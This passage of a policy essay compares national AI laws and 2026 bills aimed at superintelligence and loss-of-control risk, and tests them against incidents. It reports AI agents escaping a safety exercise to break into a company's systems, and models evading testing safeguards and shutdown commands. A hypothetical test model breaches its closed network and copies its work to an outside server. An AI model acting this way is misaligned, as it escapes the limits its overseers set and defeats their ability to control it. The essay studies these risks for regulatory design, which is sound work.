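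At the same meeting, the committee planned seven task forces, each with targets and a deadline. One, on a "national superintelligence response", works directly under the committee's standing vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo. By June 2027, it must identify ten tasks to add to the national AI action plan to prepare for an era of superintelligence.

South Korea deserves some credit for this, because few governments have an office with superintelligence in its title. But the assignment is vague. The committee fixed the number of tasks before anyone had studied what was needed, and did not specify whether the tasks should help South Korea control such systems, build them or cope with their effects on the economy. The existing plan already provides for a superintelligence research institute but gives it no work on control. The timing is also poor, because the task force is due to finish naming its tasks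 about nine months after Amodei's warning of 6 to 12 months. Ministries would then still have to find the money and staff to carry them out.

Another task force, on cyber resilience, has a clearer job. By March 2027 it must produce a system for assessing AI security and at least three scenarios for complex failures in AI data centres and recovery from them. If agents attack computer networks on a large scale, this work will probably be more useful than a list of ten tasks. The remaining task forces cover young people, international cooperation, culture, training data, and Korean chips and models. The committee planned to start all seven task forces at the end of November.

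Japan's government also decided that autumn to amend its existing law, but its November outline would add the kind of new duties that South Korea's framework discourages. Taiwan's nearest equivalent is its July risk framework, which predates the September warnings.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns about extinction from superintelligence, wrote the bill. It covers systems that could seriously damage the country's security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences, with large fines or imprisonment, and require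 monitoring and restrictions on steps towards superintelligence. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

This definition sensibly depends on what a system could do to people in authority, not on how intelligent it is. A program that can disable the police is dangerous even if it is less intelligent than a mathematical program that may be harmless because it cannot act outside a laboratory. But nobody can safely test whether a system can override the government. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the rules on earlier steps, and a court would need to know exactly which experiments those rules forbid.

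The definition doesn't mention extinction, although ControlAI's warnings do. It reaches level 2 and refers only to the security of the United Kingdom. Sobel also argued in terms of national security, telling parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that a sovereign country could not allow it. This may be good politics, because members of parliament are used to protecting national security, and a judge can more easily decide whether a machine could override British officials than whether it could kill everyone.

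The bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills seldom do, because parliament gives them little time and they usually need government support. By 15 September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back this one, and the government had replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

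In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It is the most drastic of the proposals. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one:

1. It shows, or people could easily modify it to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of fields or tasks.
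2. It is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a procedure for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also use export controls and international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

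The second definition is close to existential risk in Bostrom's broader sense. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports the slightly different wording "destruction or disempowerment". The bill reaches level 1 if it includes "destruction", but the wording in the sponsors' summary puts it at the top of level 2.

The first definition is a serious problem because it would ban a system that merely matches human performance on a broad range of tasks. Today's leading models already match people on much office work, programming and mathematics, and the summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Read literally, the bill might require the agency to oversee the destruction of products that millions of people use. The sponsors could keep the ban and avoid this result by raising the standard in the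 first definition, because the pause already covers advanced models below it.

ITIF, which also opposes South Korea's compute threshold, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection is strong against the broad first definition and a long pause, but weaker against a ban on systems that could disempower humanity. Curing a disease does not obviously require such a system, and the benefits would be worth little if people lost control of it.

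Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including Scholz and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Cappelletti judged that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had failed to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### American bills to test and block models

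Congress had a bill that explicitly addressed existential risk well before September. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department would also help Congress evaluate superintelligence, loss of human oversight and "existential threats", and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

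In March 2026, Sanders introduced another such bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that, among other things, protect humanity from existential risks. Read strictly, this restriction could apply to South Korea and Japan, whose AI laws do not mention such risks.

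The bills that Congress took most seriously in late 2026 use more modest language. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of "catastrophic risk". The first version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

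Three frontier AI bills were on the table by 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
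- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

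The power to limit the growth of capabilities is the provision in these three bills closest to what Amodei and Altman asked for in September. Unlike a ban, it doesn't require agreement on a definition of superintelligence, only on a measure of progress that companies can't easily manipulate. But it would not take effect for 18 months, and if Amodei's estimate is even roughly right, the dangerous period would begin before then.

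Anthropic's proposal is narrower than its chief executive's essay might suggest. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Under the bill, the government could block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) notes that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These thresholds are low compared with extinction. That is sensible, because officials can act on a moderate danger without first proving an extreme one.

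Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The objection is serious because a law that gives officials one power on strict conditions can imply that they have no other.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House introduced on 3 September, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for the safe use of agents. The AI Threat Prevention Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published on 4 December, would go further. It would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

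| Proposal | Gravest danger named | What officials could stop | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won's amendment (South Korea) | danger to national security or public safety | unclear; they could designate and manage a model | not passed by 7 August 2026 | 3 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | AI that overrides human authorities | development of superintelligence | introduced; government against it | 2 |
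| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | "disempowerment of humanity" | superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | unveiled September 2026 | 2, perhaps 1 |
| Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act (US) | "existential threats" | release of models outside the testing programme | introduced September 2025 | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | "catastrophic risk" | dangerous models | revised; before Congress in December 2026 | 2 |
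| Anthropic's draft (US) | over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | launch of a model | not introduced as of October 2026 | 2 |

The July attack is a useful test of these proposals. It happened during a safety exercise, so a power to block a launch would have come too late. The British ban probably wouldn't have applied, because the agents could break into a company but not override a government. Its rules on earlier steps might have applied. The Sanders bill would have required an agency to remove the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, and evaluators working inside OpenAI under the SAFE AI Act might at least have noticed the escape early.

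### Governments that reject or share the concern

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said only helped China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that there was too much alarm. The Chinese government dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Korea Herald, though its own regulator had two years earlier published guidance about AI escaping human control.

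Trump denied that AI might destroy humanity, but his officials treated powerful models as something the government might need to stop. His administration had already imposed a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect make the administration's existing approach official. That approach leaves companies dependent on the wishes of one administration, which is a good argument for putting the power to stop models into a statute with clear conditions.

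The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, by contrast, said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported the remark on 16 September, when Støre was already talking to other leaders. Five days later, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published a joint appeal to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

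*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computers. It contains three requests. Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Members of the United Nations should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

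The third request is the most ambitious because it would give governments a reason to meet before a disaster. It is also the vaguest, because "explore" commits nobody to anything and the text sets no thresholds. An institution would need access to the laboratories, most of which are in the United States and China. Neither country was among the 26 that had backed the appeal by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

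Twenty-two leaders had signed the appeal when it launched, including the president of the European Commission, the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore, and President Tokayev, who signed Kazakhstan's AI law in 2025. The leaders of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had not signed. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so its absence may have more to do with diplomacy than with AI. South Korea's absence is easier to explain, given what its science minister had written a few days earlier, although the appeal does not ask any country to slow down.

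The Nordic governments have continued to pursue the subject since then. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris, promising to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Norway will chair Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main focus for the year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

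## The laws compared, and what general principles can do about existential threats

None of the bans and licensing schemes that legislators proposed in 2026 had become law by early December. Governments still had to rely on the general AI statutes already in force. These statutes differ much more in the powers they give officials than in how they describe danger.

| Law | Main aim | Who has duties | Safety duties for the largest models | Power to stop a system | Penalties | Defence exemption | Level, and where the wording is |
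|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | safe AI in a single market | companies, public bodies | yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Commission can restrict a model's sale | up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | yes | 3 in the articles, 2 in a recital |
| South Korea | growth and trust | government, companies | yes, from 10^26 FLOP, with two more conditions | ministry can order violations to stop | up to 30 million won | yes | 3, definition and decree |
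| Japan | AI research and use | government; companies must "cooperate" | none | none | none | none stated | 4, purpose and principles |
| Taiwan | "smart nation", rights, competitiveness | government | none | only under other statutes | none | military AI is outside the risk framework | 3, Article 5 |
| Italy | responsible use of AI | government, some professions | none beyond the EU act | as in the EU act | one to five years in prison for harmful fakes | yes | 3, power to create an offence |
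| Kazakhstan | rules for AI by risk class | government, companies | none | bans on some uses | administrative fines | unclear | 3, definition of the highest class |
| Vietnam | safe development and use | government, companies | none specific to large models | suspension of some systems | administrative and criminal, details left to a decree | yes | 3, risk tiers and ethics article |

Six of the seven laws are at level 3. Yet the European Commission can take a model off the market, while Taiwan's officials can't stop a system unless another statute lets them. A law's wording is therefore a poor guide to its strength. A better guide is whether it imposes safety duties on the developers of the largest models, which only the EU and South Korea have done. Japan may follow if the Diet passes the amendment the government outlined in November.

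The laws also protect different people. Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) gives the example of hiring software that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose among job applicants. Under the EU act, the developer and the employer must protect the applicant. Under the South Korean ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller must mainly protect the employer, because the employer is the "user".

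Park, a law professor in Seoul, objects that AI "does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". The objection matters even more for extreme risks, since an escaped model could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. South Korea's Article 32, which applies to the largest models, avoids the problem because it covers risks in general.

### A model that breaks its limits in testing

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, above both the South Korean and European thresholds. Engineers test it on a closed network before release. The model finds a flaw, reaches a server outside the network and stores copies of its work there. The engineers cut it off an hour later, and nobody is hurt.

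**South Korea.** A developer would have to identify and reduce the risk and send the results to the science minister, if the model met the decree's other two conditions. No rule in force sets a deadline for this. The 24-hour deadline is in a notice that was still a draft in August, and it applies to incidents that cause harm, which this one did not. The ministry also has non-binding guidelines on Article 32, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes as covering "reasonably foreseeable" risks throughout a system's life.

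During the grace period, the ministry investigates only after deaths, human rights violations or "national damage", according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. A test that hurt nobody would probably not lead to an investigation.

Lawyers describe the ministry's power to halt the model in different ways. The law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), says the ministry can suspend any service that threatens safety. Future of Privacy Forum and Park describe a narrower power to stop companies from breaking the act. The narrower reading fits better with an article about investigating violations. If it is right, a developer that followed every procedure could keep running a dangerous model.

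In Japan, the developer would not have to tell anyone. Officials could ask for an explanation, offer advice and perhaps name the company publicly if it refused, but they could not halt the model under the AI act. The police could investigate if the outside server belonged to someone else, but it might be hard to prove that anyone intended a break-in that the model carried out by itself. The amendment outlined in November might not help, because its reporting duty apparently covers only serious harm from AI services.

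Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, confirm that Taiwan's act places no obligations on the private sector, so the developer could stay silent here too. The national strategy committee must meet after a major incident, but it can't do so if nobody reports the incident. No sector regulator has clear responsibility for an unreleased model with no particular use.

Of the laws compared, Vietnam's gives inspectors the strongest right to information when they investigate the cause of an incident. But it sorts systems into tiers mainly by the harm they could do in use, and what happens in a closed test may not count as an incident. Its clearest power to suspend a dangerous system applies only to systems in use before March 2026.

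**The EU.** The Commission would probably already know about the model because of its training compute. If the developer had signed the code of practice, it would have to assess the risk of losing control, but it might argue that the research exemption covers the test. If the Commission won that argument, it could evaluate the model, fine the developer and keep the model off the European market. The developer could still run the model in its own laboratory, where the accident happened.

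None of the five laws clearly provides the power to order a developer to shut down an unreleased model, which is the power that would matter most in this case. Legislators wrote most of these rules for products already on sale.

### When the developer is abroad

South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects users in South Korea, and officials can ask a large foreign company's local representative about a model already on sale. It is much harder to argue that a failed test in California affects South Korean users if the company hasn't released the model in South Korea.

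Park reports that no South Korean model had reached 10^26 operations by spring 2026, and cites estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Unless a South Korean model has since reached that level, the country's main rule on extreme risk can in practice apply only to foreign developers.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* lists Japan's act as not applying outside Japan. Taiwan's act places no duties on companies. Vietnam can act against a foreign system used in Vietnam, and the EU can exclude a foreign model from its very large market, but neither can send inspectors to an American laboratory unless the company or its government cooperates.

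A country can still block a foreign AI product. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible violations of the data protection law. It did not need an AI law to do this. But it could not have stopped DeepSeek's engineers from training their next model, and blocking an app would do little to protect against a model that was already attacking computers over the internet.

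### What comparative studies measure

Researchers have compared these laws in three different ways. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic method, designed for China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. An evaluator first lists all of a government's relevant laws, strategies, budgets and guidelines up to a fixed date, then scores them as a whole. This suits basic laws well because much of their effect depends on later documents.

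The method has 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefits. Evaluators break each criterion into smaller questions and score them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a proper search found no relevant provision, 2 means a vague mention, 3 a partial rule, 4 a clear rule and 5 a fully specified one. If the evidence is missing or unreadable, the evaluator leaves the question unscored instead of giving it a 1. With the standard weights, the overall score is the average of the five category scores:

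S = (C1 + C2 + C3 + C4 + C5) / 5.

This average can hide exactly the weakness that matters for existential risk. A country with no safety provisions at all and perfect scores everywhere else would get

(1 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4.2.

Prabhakar and colleagues know this and tell readers to look at the category scores before the total. They also want several people to score each country independently and publish how often their scores agree.

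Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet published a full set of scores, so their framework can't show which country regulates best. They give example scores for only one question, on legal force, where the EU and South Korean acts would get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. Japan's act might also score highly on this question because it is a statute, even though it cannot compel a company to do anything. For this reason, they treat enforcement separately.

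The Future of Privacy Forum's simpler table sets the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws side by side under eleven headings, with article numbers and no scores. Only the EU bans particular uses of AI, and Japan does not sort AI into classes of risk. The table helps lawyers find provisions quickly, but it wrongly takes the EU's definition of an AI system from the 2021 draft instead of the final act.

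It also reflects the concerns of companies that must comply with the three laws. No heading deals with loss of control or catastrophe. The table mentions the EU's duties for models with systemic risk mostly by article number, and describes South Korea's Article 32 partly under "transparency and user protection". A reader could study the table without learning that the EU tests companies' plans for keeping control of their models.

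In *Chapter 4 companion material*, the Canadian academics William Leiss and Richard Smith ask whether governments treat AI as a tool that people direct or as an actor that makes its own decisions, a question much closer to existential risk. This is one of six dimensions along which they coded the AI rules of every G20 member, using policy databases and government publications. They publish the coding online to accompany their forthcoming book, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*.

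Leiss and Smith found that every G20 member treated AI as a tool and relied on control from outside the system, through monitoring, audits and penalties. None required developers to give a system suitable goals of its own. They concluded that the rules would become obsolete if AI developed from a tool into an actor faster than governments could respond.

Their data stop in early 2025, before Japan and Italy passed AI laws and before the EU had its code of practice. They do not seem to have published a test of whether other people would code the rules the same way. The finding about outside control is also less surprising than it sounds, because a law can only bind people and companies. A parliament that wanted an AI system to have well-designed goals would still have to order the system's developer to work on them and have someone check. The Chinese scholars' 2024 draft did this with its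 duty of "value alignment", so such a law can be written.

### Whether general principles adapt

Supporters of general laws argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed statutes. They say parliament can set the direction and officials can fill in the rules as they learn more. For example, the chairman of the South Korean committee that cleared the AI bill in December 2024 wanted to pass it first and fix it later, and compared it to a vehicle moving off "with the passenger doors open".

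South Korea's experience gives the argument some support. When businesses and scholars complained about the act, the science ministry worked with about 80 outside experts to write a decree and guidelines that changed who had to do what, without waiting for parliament to amend the act. According to Park, the ministry narrowed the high-impact class so much that officials could think of few current examples beyond highly automated cars. It also had the AI Safety Institute, a public body named in the act, write the guidelines on the largest models, which was technical work that parliament could not do.

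But the ministry used most of its freedom to reduce duties. It could use the same freedom to add a test for loss of control tomorrow, and a later minister could remove it. Companies are in constant contact with the ministry, whereas few voters will spot a change to a technical notice. The way principles are applied therefore tends to shift towards the wishes of whoever helps write the details, unless the statute sets a minimum that officials can't lower.

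Park would define the roles of developers, sellers and users in the statute and leave technical detail to international industry standards. This would be an improvement for hiring software and medical devices. It would help less with loss of control, because engineers do not yet agree on what a safe superintelligent system would look like and so cannot write a standard for one.

Japan adapted differently. Eighteen months after the country passed a law without penalties, the government had an outline of a bill to add them. That is very fast compared with Japan's environmental assessment rules, and the statutory headquarters and review clause probably helped. But the government decided it needed parliament to change the law, because the original principles did not give it the powers it wanted.

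Taiwan's law has had less time to develop. *AI Basic Act*, an article published by Law.asia, highlights the act's principle of "accountability", a term that officials in Taiwan often use but that parliament has rarely put into a statute. The principle gives regulators a legal concept, which they still have to develop. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, makes the case for the short law, but the act would be a better model for a country's software industry than for controlling the most capable AI systems.

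### Who would have to act

The main objection to general principles is that people can ignore them. If a safety principle applies only to the government, a developer can disregard it without breaking the law, and an official probably can too. The usual reply is that other statutes still apply, such as those on product safety, computer crime and negligence. That is a good answer for a faulty medical device but a bad one for the failed test described above, where nobody has been harmed and no ordinary product is involved.

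A second reply is that most of these countries don't build the most capable models, so detailed duties on developers would be pointless. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan do not appear in that comparison. According to this argument, AI laws in these countries should concentrate on using AI well.

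That reasoning leaves out what customers can demand. A government can require a foreign company to report dangerous behaviour as a condition of selling its models, and small countries can copy one another's conditions so that the company writes one report for all of them. It is also out of date in South Korea, where the government wants to build its own frontier model and set up a superintelligence institute. It makes sense to write the safety rules before a national champion has invested billions in a model and has good reason to resist them.

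The exemption for defence is the hardest gap to justify in principle, because armed forces have the strongest motive to give AI control over weapons. South Korea's exemption is somewhat narrower than critics suggest, since the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as covering only systems developed and used exclusively for defence or security. A company would still have legal duties for a commercial model that the army also used. However, a version built only for the army would be exempt, and the separate defence law that a minister mentioned in 2024 still does not exist.

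Governments have good reasons to keep reports on defence systems secret and to have a different body inspect them. They can't publish the weaknesses of a weapons system, and an ordinary technology ministry shouldn't inspect one. But these reasons don't explain why the law should exempt defence entirely.

Even a perfect national law would leave a country exposed to accidents elsewhere. Imagine five countries with advanced laboratories, each with an independent 2% chance a year of a disastrous loss of control. (The figure is invented.) The chance of at least one disaster somewhere is

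1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If one country eliminates its own risk completely, the figure falls to

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%.

If all five instead cut their risk by half, it falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

Modest rules that every country with an advanced laboratory accepts can do more good than strict rules in one. In a country without such a laboratory, tighter rules on domestic development would not reduce the total danger. National laws are still useful. A country that doesn't require its companies to report accidents has no reports to share under an international agreement, and one without the power to inspect companies can't show others that it is keeping its promises. But South Korea or Japan would probably reduce the danger more by persuading the United States and China to accept a common reporting rule than by adding another principle to their own laws.

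### Would it help to name extinction?

Scholars disagree about how much the wording of these laws matters. Druzin and colleagues criticise the EU act and the Council of Europe's treaty for not directly confronting the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that the EU act requires a way to switch off high-risk systems, but think this falls short of addressing the threat itself. Prabhakar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Their framework gives governments credit for rules that cover advanced systems and their risks, whether or not the rules use terms such as "frontier AI".

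The record mostly supports Prabhakar and colleagues. In 2022 the US Congress defined existential risk as human extinction, but it gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. The EU act doesn't mention extinction, but the Commission can now enforce the act's duties on systemic risk. According to Park, South Korea's Article 32 followed the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and drew partly on California's vetoed bill on catastrophic harms. The duty in Article 32 is worded much more mildly than the warnings about extreme danger that legislators were responding to.

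Naming a risk clearly can still direct officials' attention to it. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of ethics principles that South Korea's ministries jointly issued in August, considers the challenges AI poses for individuals, society and humanity. Under humanity, the ministries mention the burden on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations. They do not mention survival or control, although companies and scientists had warned about both for years. Officials who must interpret a broad phrase will usually apply it to problems they already know.

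The American law also required researchers to write a chapter on AI, however uncertain their conclusions were, because Congress listed the kinds of threat and ordered an assessment. A basic law could do the same by requiring the government to report regularly on the risk of losing control of AI. This would cost little and would oblige a particular official to answer in writing.

The word "extinction" would add less to such an article than "loss of control", which officials can test for. Legislators may also find it much easier to win votes for the narrower term, because warnings about the end of humanity quickly become a political quarrel. Drafters could reasonably name extinction in the purpose clause, where it might discourage officials from reading the rest of the law too narrowly. But if they have to choose between the two, a reporting duty that covers near misses is far more useful.

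### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, that a government should not wait for scientific certainty before acting on a risk of serious and irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law that now extends to any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. If both steps are correct, the duty exists even without a new treaty.

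This reverses the usual burden of proof. A government that relied on voluntary guidelines would have to explain why they were enough and could not simply reply that scientists disagree about the danger.

Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and some states may deny that it binds them outside environmental law. A state's duty to protect life is also easiest to establish for people under its own authority, but most of the people an escaped model could kill would live elsewhere. Finally, a duty to "regulate" does not specify how strict the regulation must be. Japan could reply that it has already regulated through guidance, and South Korea could cite Article 32.

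The argument may be more useful in national courts than in international ones. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that a framework act on climate change failed to protect people's rights properly because it set no emission targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges were willing to find a basic law inadequate for leaving out something important. An AI case would be harder, because the climate ruling could rely on widely accepted science, and no comparable science exists on the probability of extinction from AI. But a court could order parliament to set a safety standard rather than choose one itself, much as the Constitutional Court did for the missing climate targets.

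### The case for resilience

Some people would put less effort into preventing an AI disaster and more into coping with one. A government can't control foreign laboratories, but it can make sure that water plants have manual controls, hospitals have backup power and banks can restore their records after an attack. These measures also help in earthquakes and wars and against ordinary criminals, so they are worthwhile even if the warnings about AI turn out to be wrong. They fit a basic law particularly well because the government is responsible for most of the work. South Korea's new task force on cyber resilience is a modest example.

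A country that prepared only for recovery would be relying on the disaster being small enough to survive, and nobody recovers from extinction. Unlike an earthquake, a hostile AI system might also look for the weakest point in the country's defences, and might attack the backups first.

Even so, resilience can affect the chance of extinction indirectly. Many of the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people involve familiar means, such as disease or the collapse of food and power supplies. Stocks of protective equipment and fast vaccine production would make an engineered disease less deadly, whether a person or an AI designed it. Prabhakar and colleagues place resilient infrastructure in the same category as safety tests and human oversight, which seems sensible. For a country such as Taiwan or Kazakhstan, which has no frontier AI laboratory and little influence over those elsewhere,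 resilience may well be the most effective protection its parliament can provide.
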